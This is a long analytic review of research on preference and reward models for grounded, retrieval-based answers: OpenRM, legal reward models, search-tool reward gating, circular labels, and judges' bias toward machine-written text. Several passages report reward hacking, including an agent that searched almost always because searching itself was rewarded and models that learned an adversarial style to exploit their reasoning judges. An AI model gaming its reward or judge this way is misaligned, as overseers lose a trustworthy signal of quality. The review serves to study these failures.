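The small model got 55.7% of the comparisons right before training on the groundedness data and 57.6% after. With so many pairs, the 1.9-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small. Always choosing the longer answer gets 56.7%. The finished T5 model reached 58.1%, and the best version, Llama with GPT-4's margins, reached 61.3%. Two of WebGPT's raters agreed 73% of the time, so there was room to do much better. OpenAssistant, an open preference model with about seven billion parameters, got 76.5%, but it had trained on these comparisons.

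These results suggest that training a model to prefer open-book answers over closed-book ones does little to help it rank two open-book answers. The results may also have arisen because WebGPT's answers come from a different system than the training answers, or because the two answers in each pair are often close in quality. The models also probably scored the answers without their references, which would have prevented them from checking whether the references supported the answers.

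But the result is the same on the research questions with other systems. After training on the groundedness data, agreement on comparisons between two search-assisted answers was 51.6%, no better than guessing. It rose to 57.7% with the relevant and irrelevant evidence pairs and to 62.8% with the merged answers. I think the interpretation is right, at least for this model. Both answers in such a pair contain citations and figures, so a model that relies on them has no basis for choosing between the answers.

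Two open-book answers differ in how they use their passages. *RAG-RewardBench* (2024) tests how well preference models judge this, using 1,485 preference pairs. The pairs cover general helpfulness and harmlessness, as well as combining facts from several documents, citing precisely, declining to answer when the evidence falls short, and handling conflicting sources. The researchers tested 45 preference models and concluded that building one suited to retrieval was still an open problem.

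A more direct remedy is to train on pairs in which both answers were written from the same passages. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, took 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. For each question, they made three sets of passages that included the passage with the answer and three that left it out. Four language models then answered using only those passages.

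When the key passage was present, an attempted answer ranked above a refusal, and attempts were ranked by faithfulness first, then by correctness and completeness. When the passage was missing, the refusal ranked higher. As in the court-case example above, a scorer has to use the passages to get both cases right. A judge model labelled the individual answers, and these ranking rules turned the labels into 1,220 pairs.

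Franzone and colleagues trained existing language models with DPO and used them as scorers. These models have no separate score output, so the usual score is the log-probability of the whole answer, summed over its tokens. Each token adds zero or a negative number, so longer answers tend to score lower. At an average of −0.5 per token, a 20-token refusal scores −10 and a 200-token answer scores −100. On their own legal test, they removed this difference by dividing each score by the answer's length. But DPO still trains on the sums, so length can affect what the model learns.

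The table shows how Ministral-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters, did on the legal test after different training.

| Training pairs | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Legal | 61.9% |
| General, with passages | 67.6% |
| Legal, with lengths matched | 81.8% |
| General, plus legal with lengths matched | 84.9% |

The original legal pairs barely helped. The researchers rewrote refusals and other losing answers to resemble the winners in length and structure, while keeping the fault that made them lose. This raised accuracy by about 20 points over the original pairs. The test has only 156 pairs, but a gain that large is unlikely to be chance. Some of it may come from the model recognising the templates used for the rewritten refusals. No legal expert checked the labels.

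Training also helped somewhat outside Victorian law. Before training, Ministral-8B answered "yes" to almost every yes-or-no question about US housing statutes, so it was right on 100% of the questions whose correct answer was "yes" and 0.3% of those whose correct answer was "no". After training, it was right on 60.7% and 74.2%. The same kind of training improved two Qwen models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, by less than three points on these questions, so a method that works on one preference model may do little for another.

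## Pairs built from documents, and preference models that search

A preference model can check an answer against passages only if it has them, and they help only if they are relevant to the question. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OpenReward*, changed both the training data and the preference model. They have a language model write each question from a document, so the evidence is always relevant. Their preference model, OpenRM, searches for its own evidence before choosing between two answers.

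### Starting from the document

To make a pair, Hu and colleagues sample a document and have a language model write a question from it. The model answers the question once with the document in its prompt and once with only the question. They label the answer written with the document as preferred. This produced more than 27,000 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs on Wikipedia subjects, scientific research and health.

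Writing the question from a document guarantees that the evidence is relevant, whereas Rosset and colleagues depended on Bing to return something useful. The document can also be obscure enough that a model is unlikely to know its contents, which gives the open-book answer an advantage. This addresses the main problem with the 2023 pairs, where ChatGPT often knew enough to answer well without searching.

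The drawback is that the questions don't come from real users. One printed example is about the Balanced Winnow classifier, a method for sorting texts into categories. The question is how this classifier, combined with lemmatized words, stylometric features and world knowledge, deals with fine-grained genre classification of French literary texts, as opposed to studies like Kessler et al. (1997). Only someone with the paper open would phrase a question that way. The wording also reveals much of the answer, since a model without the paper can turn each listed feature into a plausible sentence or two, as the closed-book answer does.

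The two answers are also easy to tell apart. One begins with a statement that the information provided doesn't discuss the classifier, so the answer will rely on the model's own knowledge. The other begins with the DEFT 2014 challenge, which isn't mentioned in the question. A preference model could pick the winner from these first sentences without any knowledge of classifiers. If many closed-book answers contain a statement like this, a simple text filter could remove it before training.

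A question written from a document nearly always has an answer in that document. Real users also ask questions that no page answers, or that different pages answer differently. Pairs made from documents give a preference model few examples of either case, and "the sources don't say" is almost never the better answer in them.

### How OpenRM reaches a verdict

OpenRM is a further-trained version of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a seven-billion-parameter model. It receives the question and both answers and writes its judgment as text. It is instructed to judge the answers on factual correctness, clarity, completeness and helpfulness, and to disregard their order, length and style.

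OpenRM first reasons briefly about the two answers. When it needs evidence, it writes a query between search tags, and software runs the query and inserts the results into the text. One tool searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and another searches scientific papers on arXiv. After reading the results, OpenRM can try a different query, though it is instructed to stop after two failed attempts. It ends by giving its choice as a single letter, A or B.

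In one published case, the question is how foreign influences shaped Romania's cultural identity. Answer A is a narrative with some concrete detail, and answer B is a numbered list of five influences. RM-R1, a preference model the same size as OpenRM that reasons without searching, chooses the list for its structure. OpenRM searches Wikipedia for foreign influences on Romanian culture, retrieves material on Slavic influences, judges it consistent with answer A, and chooses A because it is more detailed and specific. Hu and colleagues present this as a success for searching, but OpenRM had already identified A's level of detail before it searched, and the results don't seem to have settled any claim on which the answers differ.

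Preference models that use tools predate OpenRM. *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* introduced one called Themis, with a dataset of 15,000 examples covering seven tools, and reported an overall improvement of 17.7% in ranking answers across eight tasks. OpenRM's main additions are the pairs built from documents and reinforcement learning that trains the model to decide when to search.

A judge that picks the better of two answers is less convenient than one that scores each answer. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 verdicts, and each may need several searches. For judges without search, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training an answering model took roughly six times as long with a pairwise judge as with one that scores single answers. Pairwise judges are also hard to convert to other tasks. Huang and colleagues tested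 three language models trained as judges and found that most had overfitted to choosing between two answers. Their output was unusable in 8% to 69% of cases when they had to pick the best of four answers, and in 47% to 74% when they had to score answers one at a time.

### Rewarding a search only when the verdict is right

Hu and colleagues train OpenRM with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The model writes five judgments of the same pair, and each gets a reward. Training makes the judgments that beat the group's average more probable and the others less probable. The reward is

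$$R = R_{\mathrm{EM}} + 0.5\cdot\mathbf{1}[R_{\mathrm{EM}}>0]\cdot R_{\mathrm{tool}}$$

$R_{\mathrm{EM}}$ is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. $R_{\mathrm{tool}}$ scores the choice of search tool, and the reward ranges in the paper imply that it runs from −1 to 1. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is a gate that removes the tool score whenever the verdict is wrong. The table compares the rewards with and without the gate.

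| Verdict | Tool score | Reward with gate | Reward without gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Right | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

Without the gate, a wrong verdict after a good search gets the same reward as a right verdict with the worst tool score. Suppose all five judgments of a hard pair are wrong. The gate gives them all zero, so the model learns nothing from that pair. Without it, judgments with good searches score above the group's average, so training reinforces them despite their wrong verdicts. When Hu and colleagues removed the gate, the model searched excessively in both training and testing.

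When the reward was based only on the verdict, the model wrote shorter judgments, avoided the tools and became noticeably less accurate. Doubling the weight of the tool score made little difference, with an average accuracy of 86.9% compared with 89.6% for the standard reward.

The gate doesn't remove the incentive to search just to raise the tool score. A model that guesses is right half the time, so with the gate it earns 0.75 on average with the best tool score and 0.25 with the worst, compared with 1 and 0 without the gate. The gate therefore halves the benefit of a pointless search for this model. When all five verdicts are right, only the tool scores differ, so training can push the model to search even on pairs it could have judged from memory.

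*ProMMSearchAgent* (2026) describes a search agent with a similar problem. It learned to search nearly 100% of the time, whether or not searching helped, because its badly designed reward gave credit for searching itself. But a reward for results and format alone also led to too many tool calls in that project, the opposite of what happened to OpenRM. The difference may arise because OpenRM can get half its verdicts right by guessing, while an agent that has to produce an answer needs to find it.

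*Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training open language models, gives its search agent a positive reward only after at least two successful tool calls. Its developers acknowledge that this confirms the calls ran, but not that the answer depends on what they returned. OpenRM's reward has the same limitation, and the Romanian verdict may be an example of it. Even the basic reward for a matching verdict has this weakness, because it gives full credit to a right verdict reached for a bad reason. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that such a reward gives the same credit to every word of a judgment and doesn't directly supervise which criteria the judge chooses or how it weighs them.

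### Results on the document pairs

The test sets contain 500 Wikipedia pairs, 500 scientific pairs and 1,000 medical pairs, all made the same way as the training pairs. The table shows how often each model chose the open-book answer. Where a cell has two figures, the first is without search and the second is with search.

| Model | Wikipedia | Scientific | Medical | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
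| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75.0% / 77.0% | 46.0% / 48.0% | 33.0% / 34.0% | 51.3% / 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.2% / 72.5% | 46.6% / 54.6% | 36.0% / 42.4% | 51.6% / 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 70.0% / 76.4% | 48.2% / 58.6% | 44.0% / 53.4% | 54.1% / 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.6% / 75.6% | 49.2% / 56.1% | 51.1% / 58.0% | 58.3% / 63.2% |
| RM-R1, no search | 55.4% | 54.8% | 52.3% | 54.2% |
| RM-R1 trained on the document pairs, no search | 66.0% | 73.0% | 65.0% | 68.0% |
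| OpenRM, with search | 93.0% | 90.0% | 91.0% | 91.3% |

The scores for OpenRM, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the retrained RM-R1 are all whole numbers. That would be unlikely with 500 or 1,000 pairs, so these models may have judged samples of about 100 pairs from each set. If so, OpenRM's average has a margin of error of about three points. Sampling might also explain why OpenRM scores 89.6% in the comparison of reward designs.

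The most obvious explanation for the low scores is that the general judges don't know enough. This fits the results on the scientific pairs, where they scored 46% to 49% without search, close to chance, and GPT-4o gained ten points with search. On Wikipedia subjects, which these models know well, they agreed with the labels at least 70% of the time.

A lack of knowledge alone can't explain the medical results, however. A judge guessing at random should be right about half the time, but DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the closed-book answer in two-thirds of the pairs. Even with only 100 pairs, its 33% accuracy is more than three standard errors below half. Some feature of the closed-book answers must have consistently biased it toward them.

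The closed-book answers may have been better. A model answering a health question from memory can draw on all it has learned about the condition, while an open-book answer may stay close to one document. In 2023, people usually preferred GPT-4's answers from memory to its search-assisted ones, partly for reasons like these. But the closed-book answers may also have contained confident errors that the judges missed. With search, all four judges agreed with the labels more often on the medical pairs, which suggests that at least some of their earlier choices were mistakes. DeepSeek-V3.1's agreement rose by only one point, though, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose the closed-book answer in 58% of pairs.

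OpenRM may score high because it finds the source document and rewards the answer that resembles it. This is most likely for the Wikipedia questions, because a query close to the question could return the page it came from. Preferring the answer that matches the page is a reasonable test of groundedness, but it would unfairly penalize a correct answer that used facts from somewhere else.

Resemblance to the source probably doesn't fully explain OpenRM's accuracy, because it also scored 91% on the medical pairs. Its tools search Wikipedia and arXiv, neither of which is a medical library. It may have found good Wikipedia articles on the same conditions, or it may have identified open-book answers by their wording.

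The retrained RM-R1 shows that the wording of the answers helps a lot in picking the preferred one. Training on the document pairs raised its average by 14 points and its score on scientific pairs by 18, although it still couldn't look anything up, so it must have learned which kind of answer is preferred. Some of what it learned could be useful, such as favoring specific answers over vague ones, and some could be trivial, such as noticing when an answer admits that the document is missing.

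The remaining 23-point gap between the retrained RM-R1 and OpenRM is an upper estimate of what search adds, since the two models were also trained differently. A sharper test would be to run OpenRM on the same pairs with search results for an unrelated question. If accuracy stayed near 91%, the evidence from search would be contributing little to it.

### What 91.3% measures

The training and test labels came from the same construction rule. The 91.3% therefore measures how often OpenRM picks the answer written with the document, which may not always be the better answer.

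How far apart these can be is a matter of arithmetic. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which OpenRM agrees with the label, and $p$ the share in which the label is right. OpenRM picks the truly better answer when it agrees with a right label or disagrees with a wrong one, so its real accuracy $q$ satisfies

$$|a+p-1| \;\le\; q \;\le\; 1-|a-p|$$

If 90% of the labels are right, a judge that agrees with 91.3% of them has a real accuracy between 81% and 99%. If only 57.4% are right, as with the 2023 pairs of open-book and closed-book answers, its real accuracy is between 49% and 66%. A perfect judge would then score 57.4% on the test, far below OpenRM.

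Labels on the document pairs are probably more reliable than that, because the evidence is always relevant, but a good score on the test can't prove it. The judges' agreement of 70% to 77% on Wikipedia pairs doesn't prove it either, since GPT-4 agreed with the labels on the 2023 pairs much more often than people did.

Hu and colleagues asked three volunteers to check judgments by OpenRM and two other models on 30 cases from each of five test sets. The volunteers used a three-point scale to rate whether the judgment was coherent and whether the chosen answer was more factually correct. For factual correctness, OpenRM averaged 2.83, DeepSeek-V3.1 2.47 and RM-R1 1.73. OpenRM nearly always chose the open-book answer on document pairs, so its rating is some evidence that the labels tend to be right.

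Still, the volunteers' ratings don't track the labels closely. DeepSeek-V3.1 and RM-R1 agreed with the labels about equally often on the document pairs, but the volunteers rated their choices very differently. Two of the five test sets came from elsewhere, which could explain part of the difference in ratings. Having people compare the two answers without seeing any judgment would test the labels directly.

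Circular tests also occur when a model supplies the labels. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* used gpt-oss-120b both to label the training pairs and to measure the trained judges' accuracy. Models trained against the reasoning judges then learned an adversarial writing style that scored well with the judges and on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. A judge can therefore agree closely with the model that labelled its training pairs and still reward answers that exploit the judge's weaknesses.

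### Tests with other labels

OpenRM's lead is much smaller outside its own test sets. It scored 79.4% on PandaLM, a set of answer pairs that people labelled, and 77.7% on RewardBench. RRM, another preference model with seven billion parameters, scored 77.7% and 78.5%. The two are effectively tied, with OpenRM's average 0.4 points higher, but OpenRM trained on about 27,000 pairs and RRM on 420,000. OpenRM also beat RM-R1, which scored 72.7% and 68.3%.

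These results show that training on document pairs carries over to other kinds of comparison, but also that OpenRM is well short of the best preference models. Huang and colleagues list several with RewardBench scores of 90% to 95%, including one with eight billion parameters at 93.1%, so size doesn't explain the difference. An improved version of a Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 94.3%. The original version of that model scored only 49.5% on the document pairs, so being good at general comparisons seems to help very little with document pairs.

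Hu and colleagues attribute part of the RewardBench gap to overlap with training data. They plotted texts by similarity and found that the training sets of RM-R1, RRM and JudgeLRM lie close to RewardBench's examples, while their own training set hardly overlaps with the benchmark. This is a fair point, although similar texts aren't necessarily the same test items. RewardBench also covers chat, safety and reasoning, where searching Wikipedia and arXiv is less useful.

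The last test was whether OpenRM can choose useful training data. On UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with several answers each, it picked the answer with the higher original rating 75.2% of the time, compared with 68.9% for RM-R1. Hu and colleagues call this closer alignment with human preferences, but the ratings in UltraFeedback come from an AI model.

They then trained two answering models with DPO on the pairs each preference model had selected. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 45.9% on three question sets before training, 47.1% after training on RM-R1's pairs and 48.0% after training on OpenRM's. A three-billion-parameter model averaged 37.6%, 38.0% and 39.0%. OpenRM's biggest advantage over RM-R1 was 2.3 points on TruthfulQA, which has only 817 questions, so it could be chance. These gains are much less impressive than the 91.3%, but they are more informative because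 the question sets have independent answers.

### Other ways to give a judge evidence

A preference model that already has the evidence can read all of it instead of searching, but this works badly with long texts. In *LongRM*, Tang, Ji and colleagues (2025) tested four language models as judges on questions about a single document. Most did well when the text was shorter than 1,000 tokens, and one reached nearly 100%. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below 50%. Some of their verdicts ignored the document, and others contradicted the judge's explanation or broke the required format.

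Tang and colleagues made training data for long texts by cutting each document down to the parts that matter, having a strong model judge the answers against this short version, and then restoring the discarded parts. Training on this data raised Qwen3-8B's average score on their benchmark from 31.3 to 38.6. A second stage, which trained the model to favour judgments that agree with their own explanations, raised it to 43.9, slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro at 40.9. Random choices would score 37.5, however, so neither model is reliable. The benchmark's labels also come from automatic measures such as word overlap with a reference answer, which brings back the problem of rewarding answers for resembling the reference. A search that returns a few short passages avoids much of the difficulty with length if it returns the right ones.

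Searching isn't always the best way to get evidence, either. *Backbone-Adaptive Evidence Routing for Robust Pairwise LLM Judging* (Li, Peng and Xu, 2026) compared direct comparison, reasoning and checking against a reference answer, and found that none was best for every benchmark and judge model. Its system uses development data to choose a method for each combination of benchmark and judge model, then uses that method for the test. The system was the most accurate in all eight combinations, beating the strongest outside method by 0.87 to 7.32 percentage points. Swapping the two answers can reverse the system's preference but can't change how strong it is, which removes a common source of error in pairwise judging.

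For some tasks, a judge can get evidence by trying things out. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains judges to run Python code before giving a verdict, which suits answers that involve calculations. To compare two websites built for the same request, *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) operates both and gives the judge a record of what happened. It measures accuracy against people's choices, judging every pair in both orders. This test avoids the circularity in OpenRM's main result.

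*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research* moves further from labels by construction. It trains an agent to write long research answers and scores them against lists of criteria that change during training. New criteria can draw on facts the agent has just found in its searches, or on differences between several of its answers. Answers are scored on whether they meet these specific criteria, regardless of whether the prompt included a document.

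Rewarding factual accuracy can encourage irrelevant claims if relevance counts for too little. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared several ways of training models to be more accurate. In one, FactGRPO, the reward for a biography rose with the number of supported but irrelevant claims, because the factuality term outweighed the relevance term. Among the methods that answer at length, about two-fifths of long answers contained such filler. A preference model that searches could have the same weakness, because each irrelevant fact it confirms can make the answer look better.

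## How synthetic answers differ from answers people write

The pairs that Hu and colleagues built from documents contain no human writing. Most other preference data does, and a preference model that ranks answers on a real forum has to score users' answers and a language model's answers on the same scale. The two kinds of text differ enough that a model can tell them apart without assessing their quality. Some features that identify a machine answer, such as exact figures and named sources, also make it useful.

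### Length, layout and voice

Language models usually write more than people do. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) compared answers to a survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data. The median answer from a language model had 31 words and covered four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for people. In a classroom exercise described in *Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026), models' short answers were two to three times as long as students'. But *LLM or Human?* (2026) found the opposite for research abstracts, which averaged 189 tokens when researchers wrote them and 175 when a model did. The gap seems to depend on how much people write in a given setting.

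Answer length varies widely on Stack Exchange. In the data of Rosset and colleagues, answers average 93 words on Stack Overflow, 203 on the forum about working life and 272 on the forum for reviewing code, with standard deviations about as large as the averages. The open-book answer about the seven-day workweek had about 165 words, fewer than the average answer on its forum. Search-assisted answers have probably become longer since then. In the votes that Miroyan and colleagues collected in 2025, these answers averaged 168 words for factual lookups and 393 for requests for analysis, with four to seven citations each, depending on the type of request.

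The most detailed measurements of voice come from mental-health forums. For *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*, Saha, Jain and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo reply to each of 24,114 posts from 55 Reddit communities, then compared its replies with 138,758 written by users.

| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo compared with Reddit users |
|---|---|
| "I", "me" and similar words | 70% fewer |
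| References to the past | 62% fewer |
| Words that express certainty | 58% fewer |
| Internet slang | 97% less |
| Formality score | 30% higher |
| Repetition of words | 67% higher |
| Years of schooling the text calls for | 11 instead of 7 |
| Distance from the average reply | 57% smaller |

Two smaller open models showed much the same pattern. Mental health is an unusually personal subject, so the differences are probably smaller on a programming forum. The replies were also closed-book, and evidence passages would change some rows more than others. For example, GPT-4 Turbo used 68% fewer number words than the Reddit users, but that gap would probably narrow with the open-book prompt of Rosset and colleagues, which requires figures and dates. Passages would still not give a model a personal past to refer to.

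The models typically gave a bulleted list of suggestions, many of which recurred from post to post, such as joining a support group. Users tended to focus on one suggestion and explain it from their own experience.

Studies disagree about whether models use a more varied vocabulary than people. *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) found that models' answers had a more varied vocabulary than therapists'. They were also longer and more hedged, and used the first person less. Most of the research that *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) summarizes found that models had a less varied vocabulary. The studies may disagree partly because variety within an answer is different from variety between answers. A model can use many different words in each answer and still tell everyone roughly the same thing. In the drone survey, the average similarity between two answers was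 0.54 for the models and 0.35 for people, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. This uniformity makes machine text easy to recognize, so a preference model may need few examples to learn the style.

Small writing mistakes are not reliable evidence that a person wrote an answer. One student in the classroom exercise began a sentence with a lowercase letter, which a model rarely does unprompted. When the researchers then told a model to make typing errors, it wrote "becoz". A developer can easily add mistakes to synthetic answers, but those mistakes may not be the ones people make.

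### Opinion and experience

Forum users take sides. When someone on Reddit asked for experiences with the antidepressant Lexapro, one user replied that it hadn't worked and another that it had stopped their hot flashes. The models listed benefits and side effects when asked about a drug, and if the post asked for experiences, they pointed out that an AI has none. Users also asked the poster questions before giving advice, which the models did not do. A forum thread can include a real disagreement between people who believe what they argue, but a preference pair compares only one of their replies with a balanced summary, so the disagreement is lost.

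Rosset and colleagues gave their annotators verbatim definitions of the five principles for every comparison. Under groundedness, a good answer is described as "Not relying too much on personal opinion or experience", and the example of what to avoid is a remark that the writer's flights are always delayed at Houston airport. Anecdotes and hearsay also count against an answer, and the definition lists peer-reviewed publications, government reports, books and prominent news sites as credible sources. Under truthfulness, an answer shouldn't mislead the user with "highly opinionated information".

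Under these rules, both Lexapro replies are weak answers, even if they are honest and exactly what the person asked for. That's reasonable if the question is whether the drug works, which two anecdotes can't establish, but not if the question is what taking it feels like. Other questions, such as whether a certain landlord returns deposits or why a printer stopped working after last week's update, may be answerable only from someone else's experience. Until that person posts about it, an open-book system has nothing to retrieve. The guidelines also give little credit to people who answer from such experience.

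However, a model can find and cite the experience once someone has posted it on a forum. Miroyan and colleagues found that votes were positively associated with citations to community sites, social media and technical sites such as Stack Overflow, and negatively associated with citations to Wikipedia. The associations are small (0.06 to 0.07 on their scale, compared with 0.33 for length), but they suggest that at least some users want sources that the 2023 guidelines rank low.

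Some of the open-book answers in the 2023 pairs may be rewrites of the community answers they are compared with. The researchers sent each Stack Exchange question to Bing unchanged, which is a good way to find the original thread, and they describe no step that removes that thread from the results.

### Unlike users' answers, but not worse

In side-by-side comparisons of 556 pairs, annotators preferred ChatGPT's open-book answer to the most upvoted community answer 63.3% of the time, with a margin of error of about four points. Even without passages, they preferred ChatGPT's answer 57.2% of the time, so adding passages raised its preference rate by about six points.

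Several things may have inflated this lead. The annotators were contractors rather than the people who had asked the questions, and their guidelines discouraged the personal testimony that forum users offer. The annotators also seem to have found community answers harder to assess. When the alternative was a user's answer to a different question, they chose the on-topic answer 83.9% of the time if it was open-book but only 73.9% if it was the top community answer. A terse reply that assumes the reader knows the subject may be excellent for the person who asked but nearly impossible for anyone else to understand. Miroyan and colleagues similarly note that in their data, only the user knows what the question was for. Three experts who judged 100 of those users' votes agreed with the user 68% of the time, excluding ties.

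Synthetic answers did worse in a study of programming questions. As Liu (2026) summarizes it in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Kabir and colleagues had users compare ChatGPT's answers with the accepted human answers. ChatGPT's were longer and often wrong. Users preferred them about a third of the time, roughly half of the 63.3%, and usually for their style. Accepted answers to programming questions may be better than the average top answer across Stack Exchange, and code that doesn't run is easier to catch than a doubtful claim about office life.

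The same answer can also be better in one respect and worse in another. A clinical psychologist on Saha and colleagues' team rated 100 of the machine replies from 1 to 5. The replies averaged 5.00 for factual accuracy, but 2.64 for responding to the details of the post and 1.82 for emotional attunement. These scores are consistent with replies that give sound information but poor support. However, they come from one person, who didn't rate the users' replies, so they don't show whether the machine or the users did better.

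A preference model could agree with the annotators on 63% of the 556 pairs just by preferring machine text to forum text, since it would then always choose the open-book answer. It would be wrong on all of the roughly 204 pairs where the annotators chose the community answer, which are the pairs that test whether it can recognize a good human answer.

### One scale for two kinds of text

Suppose a preference model's score has two parts:

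$$f(x) = q(x) + b\,m(x)$$

Here $q(x)$ is the model's estimate of quality, $m(x)$ is 1 if a machine wrote the answer and 0 if a person did, and $b$ is a bonus for machine text, or a penalty if it is negative. When the model compares two community answers, $m$ is zero for both and $b$ drops out of the loss. The model therefore can't learn $b$ from pairs of upvoted and less upvoted answers, however many there are.

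The model trained on upvotes alone behaved as if $b$ were negative. When Rosset and colleagues plotted its scores for answers to held-out Stack Exchange questions, open-book answers scored below users' answers to different questions. Adding the related-question negatives partly corrected this. The groundedness data was the smallest addition that put the groups of answers in a sensible order.

When ChatGPT merges the two most upvoted answers, it may add information of its own. To filter the merged answers, the researchers measure what share of each original's short word sequences reappears in the merged answer. They add the two shares to get a score from 0 to 2, and keep answers that score between 0.35 and 1.85. This removes answers that either ignore the originals or just paste them together.

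In the printed example, someone asks why some conferences with double-blind review still want the authors' names. The top answer, at 55 words, guesses that the organizers need to avoid sending a paper to one of its own authors. It also explains that double-blind only means that authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities, and doesn't involve the organizers. The other answer lists two reasons: conflicts of interest, and authors being added or removed after acceptance. The merged answer gives all three reasons in 108 words, but it also restates the question, adds that fairness is important, and states the guess as fact. It omits the explanation of double-blind, which arguably resolved the asker's confusion.

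The table shows how often each model scored a merged answer above the most upvoted community answer.

| Scorer | Merged answer on top |
|---|---|
| Small model, upvotes only | 25.7% |
| + related questions | 47.0% |
| + groundedness | 66.3% |
| + corrupted answers | 58.2% |
| + relevant against irrelevant evidence | 59.7% |
| + merged answers | 97.4% |
| Llama, all pairs, constant margin | 99.0% |
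| Llama, all pairs, GPT-4's margins | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 as a judge (249 pairs) | 77.5% |
| People (the same 249 pairs) | 80.3% |

The jump from 59.7% to 97.4% came when the researchers added the merged pairs to training. In all of these pairs, ChatGPT wrote the winner and a forum user wrote the loser, so a positive $b$ is an easy way to reduce the loss. Hardly anything in the rest of the data discourages a positive $b$. Rosset and colleagues checked only one type of pair in which a person wrote the intended winner and ChatGPT wrote the loser. These pairs compared the top community answer with a corrupted one. People chose the community answer in 61% of them, below the 70% needed to stay in the training set. If the researchers applied their rule as written, the machine-written answer won every remaining comparison with a human-written one.

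It's tempting to read the gap between 97% or 99% and people's 80% as the size of the bias, but the two figures measure different things. A preference model compares two numbers and gives the same verdict every time, whereas people make mistakes. Let $p$ be the share of pairs in which the merged answer really is better, and $a$ the chance that annotators pick the better answer. The share of pairs in which they choose the merged answer is then

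$$pa + (1-p)(1-a)$$

An observed share of 80.3% corresponds to a $p$ of about 95% if $a$ is 0.839, as in the comparison with answers to a different question. If $a$ were 0.803, $p$ would be 100%, and a scorer that always chose the merged answer would always be right. A model that matched people's 80% exactly could still be biased, because it could be choosing the merged answer in the wrong 80% of comparisons.

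Comparing the small model's choices with people's on individual pairs would be more informative. People chose the community answer in about 49 of the 249 pairs. If the model chose the synthetic answer 97.4% of the time, it would choose the community answer in only about six, and so would disagree with people in at least 43. It is unclear how many of those disagreements would be due to annotators' mistakes. Having experts in each subject judge the 49 pairs again would help to settle this.

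Rosset and colleagues suspected overfitting based on a plot of the two Llama models' scores for human and ChatGPT answers. The suspicion is plausible given how the pairs were built, but score distributions alone can't show whether a gap in scores comes from style or from a real difference in quality. Telling them apart requires changing the style while keeping the content the same.

### The ranking of community answers

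Synthetic training data could also make a preference model worse at ranking the answers people write. To test this, the researchers mixed the answers to each question with about 40 or more answers to related questions and had the models rank them. The table gives the average of one divided by the rank of the most upvoted answer, so a perfect score is 1. None of the training data came from the three Reddit forums.

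| Scorer | Stack Exchange | Reddit, simple explanations | Reddit, science | Reddit, history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, upvotes only | 0.312 | 0.111 | 0.148 | 0.240 |
| + related questions | 0.643 | 0.545 | 0.532 | 0.631 |
| + groundedness | 0.655 | 0.551 | 0.519 | 0.614 |
| Small model, all pairs | 0.646 | 0.536 | 0.516 | 0.617 |
| Llama, constant margin | 0.749 | 0.655 | 0.605 | 0.696 |
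| Llama, GPT-4's margins | 0.749 | 0.653 | 0.608 | 0.697 |
| GPT-4, ranking all answers at once | 0.455 | 0.396 | 0.351 | 0.378 |

Almost all of the improvement came from the related-question negatives, which contain no machine-written text. The synthetic pairs then left the ranking on Stack Exchange unchanged and lowered it on Reddit by 0.009 to 0.016. This small loss is probably not sampling noise, since there were about 20,000 Reddit questions, but it could reflect chance differences between training runs.

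The scores are less impressive than they look because most of the task is spotting answers to the wrong question. Stack Exchange questions in this test have an average of 3.6 answers of their own. A model that ranked these first in random order would score 0.61 on a question with three answers and 0.52 on one with four. The small model's 0.646 isn't far above that. On the Reddit science forum, with 6.5 answers per question, the same method would score about 0.39, so the model's 0.516 shows more ability to predict which answers users liked.

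The two Llama rows matter most because the models rank community answers almost identically but differ by 40 points on merged answers. A test on human answers alone can't detect $b$, because $b$ drops out when only human answers are compared.

### How other scorers treat machine text

Judges that never trained on these pairs can favor machine text too. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine language models choose between human and machine summaries of the same article. They used only articles whose human summary had 95 to 105 words and asked for machine summaries of about 100 words, so length could hardly explain the result. They presented each pair in both orders and counted a choice only if it was the same both times. The judges rarely chose the human summary. In nearly every model, the preference for machine text was stronger when the two summaries shared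 fewer words. The preference held even for summaries by a model with a billion parameters.

People did not judge the same pairs, however, so the machine summaries may sometimes have been better. The judges were also small, with at most about 12 billion parameters. GPT-4 showed no such preference in the 2023 data. It chose the top community answer over ChatGPT's closed-book answer in 52.7% of pairs, while people chose it in 42.8%. A preference for machine text is therefore a risk to check for in each judge.

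Fang and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which language models recognized text from the same model and preferred it to text from others. If a developer uses one model both to write the open-book answers and to judge them, the judge could therefore confirm the intended labels too often.

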